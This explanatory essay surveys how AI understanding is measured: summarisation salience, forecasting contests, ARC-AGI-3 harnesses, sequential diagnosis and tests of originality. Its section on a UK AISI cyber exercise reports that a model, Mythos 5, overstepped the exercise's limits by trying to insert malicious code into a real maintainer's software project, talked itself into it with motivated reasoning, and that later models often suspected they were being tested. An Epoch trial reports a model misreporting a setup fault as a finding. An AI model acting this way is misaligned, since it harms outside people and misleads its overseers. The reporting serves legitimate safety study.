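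A market price can reflect only possibilities that somebody has thought of, and the most valuable scientific questions sometimes introduce a new one. Once Clever Hans had performed without his trainer, most experts were sure that he could do arithmetic. Someone who is certain of an explanation has no uncertainty to reduce, so the formula gives every further question an expected gain of zero. That includes the question Pfungst used to solve the puzzle, which was whether Hans could answer when the questioner didn't know the answer.

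A defender of the formula could reserve some probability for "something else", but to calculate a question's gain they would also have to say how likely each answer is if "something else" is true, and nobody can do this for an explanation they haven't thought of. If they assumed that Hans would be as likely to fail as to succeed in that case, Pfungst's question would get a positive score, but the question of whether Hans can add on Tuesdays would get the same score.

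## Picking out the information that matters

Whoever asks a question has to notice what is missing. A reader with a long document may already have every fact they need and still be stuck, because they have to work out which facts those are. Suppose a school caretaker writes four pages about the hall, mentioning among much else that it has seven rows of eight chairs, that five of the chairs wobble a bit, that the curtains are new and that the fire door sticks. A teacher could use the report to test three abilities that people often confuse:

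- **Finding a stated fact:** The pupil has to say what is new in the hall.
- **Ignoring irrelevant material:** The pupil has to say how many chairs there are. The five wobbly ones shouldn't change the answer.
- **Judging importance:** The pupil has to say what the head teacher should know before Friday's concert.

A word processor's search function can find the word "new". Counting the chairs takes more thought, but the pupil knows from the question that only facts affecting the number are relevant. The report doesn't mark the fire door as more important than the curtains, so to pick it out the pupil has to know what happens at concerts and what a crowd needs in a fire. Judging importance therefore comes closest to understanding, because it depends on knowing what follows from each fact.

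Shallow methods can do well at summarisation. Newspapers put the important facts first, so for years a program that copied the first three sentences of an article was hard for more sophisticated summarisers to beat.

### Hidden facts and distracting details

Researchers usually use a "needle in a haystack" test to measure how well a model finds information in a text. They insert one unrelated sentence, such as a remark about the best place to eat a sandwich in San Francisco, into a long text and ask the model about it. The score is the share of trials in which the model retrieves the sentence. They record it separately for different text lengths and sentence positions, since a model may miss a sentence in the middle that it would find at the end. A high score shows that the model can use the whole text, but it is very weak evidence of understanding.

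To test whether a model can ignore irrelevant information, researchers compare its accuracy on a problem before and after they add a useless sentence. Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, did this with 100 school mathematics problems, from which they generated about 58,000 variants. In one, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't affect Jessica's age. With the simplest prompts, the models of the time consistently solved no more than 18% of the problems they could solve without the added sentences. This measure is strict, because one wrong answer on any variant of a problem counted as a failure on that problem. Telling the models that they could ignore irrelevant information helped.

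*GSM-Symbolic*, the Apple paper with the kiwi problem, repeated the idea with models from 2024, adding details that looked relevant but weren't. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, a small model, and by about 17 for o1-preview. Neither team gave its problems to people, so we don't know how many pupils would also subtract the five kiwis.

All of those models were several generations old by late 2026. Both sets of problems have been public for years, so only newly written problems could show whether the weakness has gone. The office work described below provides more recent evidence that leading models include things they should leave out.

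### Precision and recall

Importance has no answer key, so examiners compare a model's choices with those of experts. Suppose experts list the ten key findings of a study. A model's summary makes eight points, and six of them are on the list. Recall is the share of the experts' findings that the summary includes, and precision is the share of the summary's points that are on the experts' list:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{6}{10}=0.6,\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{6}{8}=0.75$$

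It is easy to get a perfect score on either by giving up on the other. If the study contains forty statements, a model that copies them all has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25. A model that states only the one finding it is surest of may have a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.1. Examiners often combine the two in the F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times0.75\times0.6}{0.75+0.6}\approx0.67$$

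The model that copied everything gets 0.4, and the one with a single point gets 0.18.

Experts seldom choose the same findings, although everything above treats the list as settled. Suppose four experts each list ten findings and together name eighteen different ones. Three findings are on all four lists, four are on three lists, five are on two and six are on only one. The model's summary includes two findings that all four experts named, two that three named, one that two named and one that only one named. Its other two points are on nobody's list. The summary's scores depend on how many experts must name a finding before it counts.

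| A finding counts if it is on | Findings that count | Of these, in the summary | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four lists | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| At least three lists | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| At least two lists | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any list | 18 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

To avoid this problem, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the pyramid method in 2004, which keeps every finding and weights it by the number of experts who chose it. The model's summary earns 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 17. The best possible summary with eight points would include the three findings worth 4, the four worth 3 and one worth 2, for a total of 26. The model therefore scores 17/26, or 0.65.

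Disagreement between experts also limits how high a machine's score can sensibly be. If two experts each list ten findings and have seven in common, each has a recall and precision of 0.7 against the other's list. A machine that scored 0.95 against one of them would have learned that expert's own preferences.

### What models keep when space runs out

Researchers can also study what a model treats as important without an expert list. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarise the same documents at several lengths. They assumed that a model ranks highest the information it keeps in its shortest summaries. They took questions that the documents answer and checked which ones could still be answered from each summary. For example, if a ten-word summary of an article about a factory fire includes the number of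 deaths, and only the 200-word summary mentions what the factory made, the model ranks the deaths above the product.

Across four collections of documents, the models' rankings were consistent, even between models of different sizes from different companies. Models that give contradictory answers about whether a poem is a haiku seem to choose consistently what to keep when they summarise. But the rankings matched people's judgements of importance only weakly, and Trienes and colleagues could not recover them by asking the models directly what mattered. A user who asks for the three most important points of a report, and then for a short summary, may get two different selections.

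The weak match with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people match each other, since a model can't agree closely with judges who disagree among themselves. The agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, either. Models from different companies may agree because their makers trained them in similar ways on similar text. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), which applies the same method to the arguments models give on contested topics, describes research by Peter and colleagues in which later stages of training systematically changed which topics a model emphasised.

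### Summaries that claim more than the study did

A summary can include the right finding but leave out its limits. For example, a trial might find that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 men over sixty. If a summary said only that "the drug lowers blood pressure", an examiner would probably count this as a match for the finding on the experts' list, so leaving out who was tested would lower neither precision nor recall.

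Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for losses of this kind in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The originals were 200 abstracts and 100 full clinical articles from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They marked each text as broad if it stated a result in at least one of three ways:

- as a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no indication of how many people it applied to
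- in the present tense, where the past tense would have confined it to the people studied
- as a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a therapy, where a narrower text would only describe its effect

The study used three prompts: one asked only for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the last told it to avoid inaccuracies. The table gives the number of broad summaries of the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts were broad themselves.

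| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader. Newer models also tended to be worse than older ones, and in the full set of abstracts LLaMA 3.3 70B was the worst. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception, with summaries that didn't differ measurably in breadth from the originals. Minimising the randomness in the models' word choice cut the odds of a broad summary by 76%.

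Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of clinical articles with the ones experts wrote of the same articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries weren't measurably broader than the articles. The odds that a model's summary was broad were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. A ratio of odds can be much larger than the ratio of frequencies. If 30% of the experts' summaries were broad, for example, about 68% of the models' would be, a little over twice the share. The comparison covered only OpenAI's models and DeepSeek, and left out Claude, which had done best on the abstracts.

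Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. "The drug lowers blood pressure" may well be correct, and scientists often write this way. This only partly excuses the summaries, because the reader asked what the study found and the model left out whom the finding applies to. The newest models in the experiment date from early 2025, so it doesn't show whether models from late 2026 do the same.

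### Real work at Epoch AI

In these experiments someone else had already made the findings. Judging which of one's own results matter is harder, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested this on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background material as a new employee, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

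The score was the share of items that the work satisfied on a list of what Epoch expects from an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the items they satisfied may have been the easier ones and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece.

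In two of the failures, a model misjudged what was important. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on reply length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The answers really were missing, but anyone who understood the experiment would have suspected the limit first, much as Pfungst suspected the questioners' faces. In the other failure, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but put so much information into a chart that it communicated little. Epoch's own designer made a clean and simple one.

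*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported on six models, including those two. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded by hand and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

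That preference may be the most serious of the weaknesses, because it undermines the obvious remedy of producing several drafts and keeping the best. The Battleship add-on improved Llama's play by using a formula for expected information gain to choose among the model's ideas. Nobody has such a formula for the importance of a finding, so a model has to rely on its own judgement, which favoured the worse work.

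The standard was one organisation's, and a chart that falls short of it may be good by another reasonable standard. Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the models look worse. In October it dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. A collection that drops tasks once models master them will always show models failing. The missing answers matter whatever one's taste in charts, though, since any reader would want to know that the experiment had a faulty setting.

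### Forecasting

Forecasting contests can be scored without an expert's opinion, because the forecasts are compared with what happened. They also rule out data contamination, since nobody can memorise an answer that doesn't exist yet. A forecaster reads a lot of news, most of it irrelevant to the question, and has to decide which facts should change the probability and by how much.

Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has run contests between AI systems, or bots, and professional forecasters. In early 2026 the questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March. The 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals forecast 99 of them. Bots had an hour and a half to forecast each question, while the professionals had three days and could discuss it with each other. The organisers hid the professionals'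 forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. They chose the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions and combined their forecasts, usually by taking the median. They combined the professionals' forecasts the same way.

For a question with two or more fixed answers, the bot team's score is

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to what happened}}$$

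Suppose the bots give a 70% chance that OpenAI will file in time and the professionals give 80%. If it files, the bots score $100\ln(0.7/0.8)=-13.4$. If it doesn't, the bots gave that outcome 30% and the professionals gave it 20%, so the bots score $100\ln(0.3/0.2)=+40.5$. If the true chance is 80%, the bots' average score is $0.8\times(-13.4)+0.2\times40.5$, or about $-2.6$. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

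The table shows the average score per question for each contest. The last column converts that score into a typical ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it.

| Contest | Bot team's score | Share of the professionals' probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
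| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) calls the latest gap small relative to how much scores vary from question to question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. A statistical tie means that the contest couldn't separate the teams, which doesn't show that they are equal. In spring, for example, the margin of error ran from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished the summer ahead of every bot, down from nine in spring. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

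Other comparisons point the same way, with some dissent. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It said language models had not equalled its superforecasters in the company's client work, though the sample was small. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who thought in 2025 that models couldn't compete with the best people, has changed his mind. He has since worked with an AI forecasting company, but his *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) also reports that, as of late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone.

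Nobody can memorise the answer to a question about the future, but a forecaster may still be able to copy a good one. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), checked whether anybody improved on that price. Of 527 forecasters, human and machine, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better by more than luck would explain among so many. The two that came closest were an AI system and the median of the superforecasters. On those questions, a machine could match the best people by repeating the price, so parity there is weak evidence of judgement. Metaculus's precautions make its tie more convincing, although a bot that searches the web might still find a market price for the same event.

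A forecasting score also can't show how much of a bot's skill lies in selecting facts. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of searching for news, and the best-performing news service was not clearly better than no research. The margins of error were wide and the model was more than a year old, but some of these bots may have been relying mostly on general knowledge of how often things change. Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots that differed in how long the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned longer scored higher in every pair. With longer reasoning, GPT-5.1's average rose from 4.6 to 11.3 on Metaculus's scale for comparing bots. Both bots in each pair had the same kind of news, so the improvement came from how they used it.

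Good Judgment's best argument concerns news that attracts attention without changing the odds. It describes superforecasters who barely moved their estimates while the US central bank had given no signal, and who turned out to be right. It argues that an AI system that follows market prices would have moved with the market. Checking this would require scoring forecasters separately on questions where widely covered news led to no change, because an average over all questions combines credit for spotting the fact that matters with credit for sensibly expecting no change.

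## Acting on what has been found

A forecaster states a probability and waits for the outcome, without affecting it or having to decide what to do next. Suppose instead that the pupil has read the caretaker's four pages and has to set out the hall for Friday's concert. The pupil must form a picture of the hall, commit to it by moving chairs, and change the plan if the back row blocks the fire door. A written answer can say "enough chairs for everyone", but the pupil has to put out a definite number.

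Mistakes also accumulate in long tasks, because each step builds on earlier ones. A hypothetical worker who gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices a mistake would get a twenty-step job right only 54% of the time. A second worker who makes as many mistakes but notices and repairs nine in ten would get it right 94% of the time. An exam made up of separate questions would give both workers 97%.

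Acting is easier than answering in one respect. A pupil can see whether an attempt worked, so even one with no idea what to do can keep trying until something does. A good test of acting therefore has to count each attempt against the pupil.

### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the ARC puzzles, released a test of this kind in March 2026. In the first two versions of ARC, the solver studies finished examples that somebody else chose. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 short games in which the player has to produce the examples by acting. Each game has several levels, and each turn goes as follows:

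1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of sixteen colours.
2. The player takes one action, which may be pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Each game allows only some of these.
3. The game shows what changed and waits. Nothing moves while the player thinks.
4. When the player meets the winning condition, the next level begins. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

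The model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which shape they control, or what counts as winning.

Suppose a key in an invented game moves a blue square to the left, so the player guesses that they control it. The square stops at a grey line, so grey may be a wall. A yellow square in the corner looks like a destination, but nothing happens when the player reaches it, because the blue square must first touch a switch that turns the blue square yellow. A player with a good model of the game will go back to the one object they haven't touched. The player has then explored, worked out rules, guessed a goal and revised a plan, the four abilities the designers wanted to test.

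The designers allowed only ideas that people have without schooling, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that random play would almost never complete a level beyond the introductory one. Companies can see 25 of the games, and the official scores come from 55 others.

### Counting the moves

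For each level $l$, the score compares the number of actions the player took, $a_l$, with a human baseline, $h_l$:

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Because of the square, a player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. An uncompleted level scores 0. Level $l$ has weight $l$ in the average, so the easy first level counts least. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the player completed. The table shows the calculation for an invented game with five levels.

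| Level | Human baseline | Player's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 0.44 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 5 |

The weighted average is 4.81 / 15, or 32%, although the player completed four of the five levels.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions sent to the game count, so a model can reason at great length before each move without penalty. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs, regardless of how much it reasons.

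People can solve all the games in the sense that the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. The baseline for a level is the median result among only the people who completed it. A typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the others.

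Leading models scored far less at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok-4.20 0.1%. Completing only the first of five levels in every game, at the human pace, would have scored 1/15, or 6.7%, so the models mostly failed the tutorial levels.

Crude exploration could do better, at least on easier material. The best entry in a 2025 preview competition scored 12.58% on three unseen games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried a great many of them. The scoring penalises trial and error heavily, but this approach can still earn points.

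### What the model is allowed to remember

Scores rose quickly after the launch. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% in July, a record at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% that month, which puzzled its makers because the model had recently solved an old problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

OpenAI blamed the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and its own brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that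 it used the same setup for every company to keep the comparison fair.

ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it uses its provider's methods for preserving reasoning and summarising a long record. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's methods, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

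Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.7%, presumably with Anthropic's own setup. Claude therefore leads OpenAI's model by almost nine points when models depend on their own notes, but trails it by two when they don't.

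The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between Astra's scores as a reason to discount the higher one, which is too harsh. The provider's setup contains nothing about the games and only preserves what the model itself has seen and thought, whereas researchers built their own knowledge of the game into the Battleship add-on. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the provider's setup is the fairer comparison with them. Memory is not enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol had it too and reached only 38.3% on easier games.

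The standard score still measures a real skill, because a model that will forget everything except its notes has to judge what will matter later, much as a summariser does. Astra was much better at this when it reasoned longer, scoring 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With its provider's setup it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, even with reasoning switched off. With reasoning off there can have been little reasoning to preserve, so the improvement there probably came from a better record of the game.

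Some harnesses supply the ability being tested. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on one other game the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, while on a second the model scored 0% with or without it. The designers of ARC concluded that testing with a harness tuned to known games mostly measures the skill of the people who tuned it. They also took the 97.1% as proof that the model could read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* disagrees, arguing that success in the games depends on perception rather than planning.

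The best evidence that Astra worked out the rules is how few moves it needed. With its provider's setup, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average, which blind search can't do. It kept notes in shorthand on the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its next steps. In a further setup that let it write and run code, it built a program to find routes through a maze with guards, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what the game showed, so that it could correct its picture of the game when they were wrong.

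ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on efficiency even after machines could finish the games. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence, because every game has fixed rules and a definite end. Astra cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried. Even if the test games are secret, a company could train a model on thousands of generated games in the same style. The designers believe something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two versions of ARC.

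### Diagnosing a patient in stages

A doctor, unlike a player in a game, has to choose between actions with different prices, such as a free question and an expensive scan. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that require this kind of choice. The player, a doctor or a model, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding near the tonsils, and who hasn't been helped by antimicrobial drugs. The player may then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

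A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper. It gives only the findings that the player requests, refuses vague requests such as "blood work", and doesn't interpret results. At first it answered "not available" when the file had no result for a test, but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track, so Nori and colleagues had it invent a plausible result that fits the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

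Another model marks the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Each visit to the doctor costs $300, and each test costs what a large American health system charged for it in 2023.

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft also wrote instructions that make one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks tests that would tell them apart, and a third looks for evidence against the disease ranked first. A fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work. The table shows the results for 21 doctors and for models from 2024 and 2025.

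| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel barely changed o3's accuracy but greatly reduced its spending. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 suspected the antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. With the panel, it considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795. Unlike the Battleship add-on, the panel added no knowledge or calculations. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it until it had instructions on how to proceed.

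The comparison with doctors is much weaker than the one between models. All 21 doctors were generalists, and 17 worked in primary care, where a doctor would normally send patients like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines and reference works, because the answers are online. They also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as they could, and the doctors averaged 11.8 minutes on each. The best of them got 41% right, less than GPT-4o. Nori and colleagues suggest that a hospital team of generalists and specialists might be a fairer comparison than a single doctor.

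The choice of cases matters more than the choice of doctors. The journal publishes cases because they are rare or instructive. None of these patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the test can't measure false alarms. A player that suspected a rare disease in everybody would do well here, but in general practice it would send healthy people for biopsies. Memorisation is a smaller worry, because the models did at least as well on the 56 newest cases, which were the ones the doctors saw, as on the older ones. Most of those 56 were published after the models' training ended.

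The price list also leaves out pain, risk and delay, and a wrong diagnosis costs no more than a right one. The exercise ends when the player names a disease, so it doesn't test whether the player would notice that a treatment wasn't working.

### Saying that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

So far, success has depended on working out the situation correctly, but a model sometimes describes its situation correctly when asked and then acts as though it had not. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, set Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left the internet connected and the model's usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise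 in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run with a simulator in place of the internet. They restarted the model from a summary of its own work and added up to sixteen clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 about the situation, it usually said after about four clarifications that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When they let it carry on instead, it still attacked, or prepared to attack, in all 25 runs that included all sixteen clarifications.

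Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in circumstances where the models said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers changed the question to ask only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all of them Claude.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of a similar kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of the runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was lower for later Claude models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the later models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests.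 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Whether such a gap counts against a model's understanding depends on what causes it. The pupil who can do the sum but brings only fifteen chairs may be avoiding a long walk to the storeroom. We would then call the pupil lazy and wouldn't doubt their arithmetic. If the pupil had nothing to gain by bringing too few chairs, we would start to wonder about their arithmetic.

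Mythos 5 looks more like the lazy pupil. The attack would have advanced its assigned task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which favoured going ahead. For instance, Mythos 5 treated a public mention of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI, although many human programmers mention such tools. It gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. When it gave up an attack in the invented scenarios, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

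Mythos 5 usually held back when told to, continuing in only three of 25 runs after the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly said not to attack. None of the sixteen earlier clarifications about who would suffer had ever stopped it. Someone who saw the harm and cared about avoiding it would have stopped without being ordered to.

A difference of aims may not be the whole explanation. Models mentioned possible harm to real people in their reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the rest, they seem not to have considered it. Similarly, in PotARCin, models broke rules that they had stated correctly in another conversation. A model might know that an attack would hurt somebody but fail to use that knowledge in the middle of a long technical job, just as o3 failed to think of hand sanitiser.

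A model's aim can also affect its judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after each step of a replay, and it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

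Mythos 5 would do well on questions about harm in an exam like Leyton-Brown and Shoham's. Its answers suggest that it could work out what the attack would do, but they were a poor guide to its conduct. Anyone who thinks that grasping a harm includes being moved by it will say that Mythos 5 didn't fully understand, and no further questioning would change their mind. An examiner who only wants to know whether the model forgot the harm or disregarded it could make it write down its judgement before every step. If it then stopped, it had known about the harm but not used that knowledge. If it wrote that the next step would hurt a real person and took the step anyway, forgetting could not explain its action.

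## Discovery as a test

If a pupil brought to class a proof nobody had found before, the teacher could rule out rote learning and would have to look for another explanation.

### Lovelace's objection

People doubted that a machine could make discoveries long before anyone had built an electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

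Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper. If she meant that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied, then people may be no better, since nobody can be certain that their original work didn't grow from what they had been taught. If she meant that a machine can never surprise us, he thought she was wrong, because machines often surprised him. He thought people overlook this because they imagine that a mind sees every consequence of a fact as soon as it learns the fact, which makes working out consequences seem worthless. Mathematics consists largely of working out consequences, and it can take a very long time. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread out, was proposed in 1859 and first proved 167 years later.

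Turing also expected machines to learn, and thought their teachers would often not know what was going on inside them. Lovelace's description hardly fits such a machine.

### Turing Test 2.0

Some later tests require a machine to originate something. Riedl's *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) proposed judging machines by the creative works they make. In an earlier Lovelace test, by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, a machine passed only if the information behind its result came from neither its programming nor its training. If Turing's reply to Lovelace is right, few people would pass an equivalent test.

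Mappouras (2025), in *Turing Test 2.0*, defines general intelligence as the ability to turn information that a system holds but can't use into information it can use, which he calls functional. In Searle's Chinese room, the rule book is functional information because it lets the man answer notes in Chinese. The meaning of the notes is non-functional because he can't read Chinese. If a note explained how to escape from the room, he could only match its characters to others.

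Let $F$ be a system's functional information and $N$ its non-functional information. The examiner picks a task that the system can solve only with some further functional information $i$, and the test has three rules:

1. $i\subseteq N$, so the system already holds the information in a form it can't use.
2. $i\cap F=\varnothing$, so the system can't already use it.
3. Nobody tells the system anything more, except whether each attempt succeeded.

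A system that comes to solve the task consistently has crossed what Mappouras calls the General Intelligence Threshold, and its functional information has grown to $F\cup i$. Passing any one test of this kind is enough to show that a system has crossed the threshold, so a system that fails one test might still qualify by passing another.

Suppose a pupil can recite the multiplication table and has counted the chairs in many halls one by one, but nobody has told the pupil that the two are connected. If the pupil notices that seven rows of eight always come to the number the table gives for seven eights, and uses the table for every hall from then on, the pupil has crossed the threshold. Mappouras's own example is Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma cipher. Turing knew how the machine worked and had the intercepted messages. He noticed that names, dates and weather reports kept recurring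 in them, and used this to decode messages much faster.

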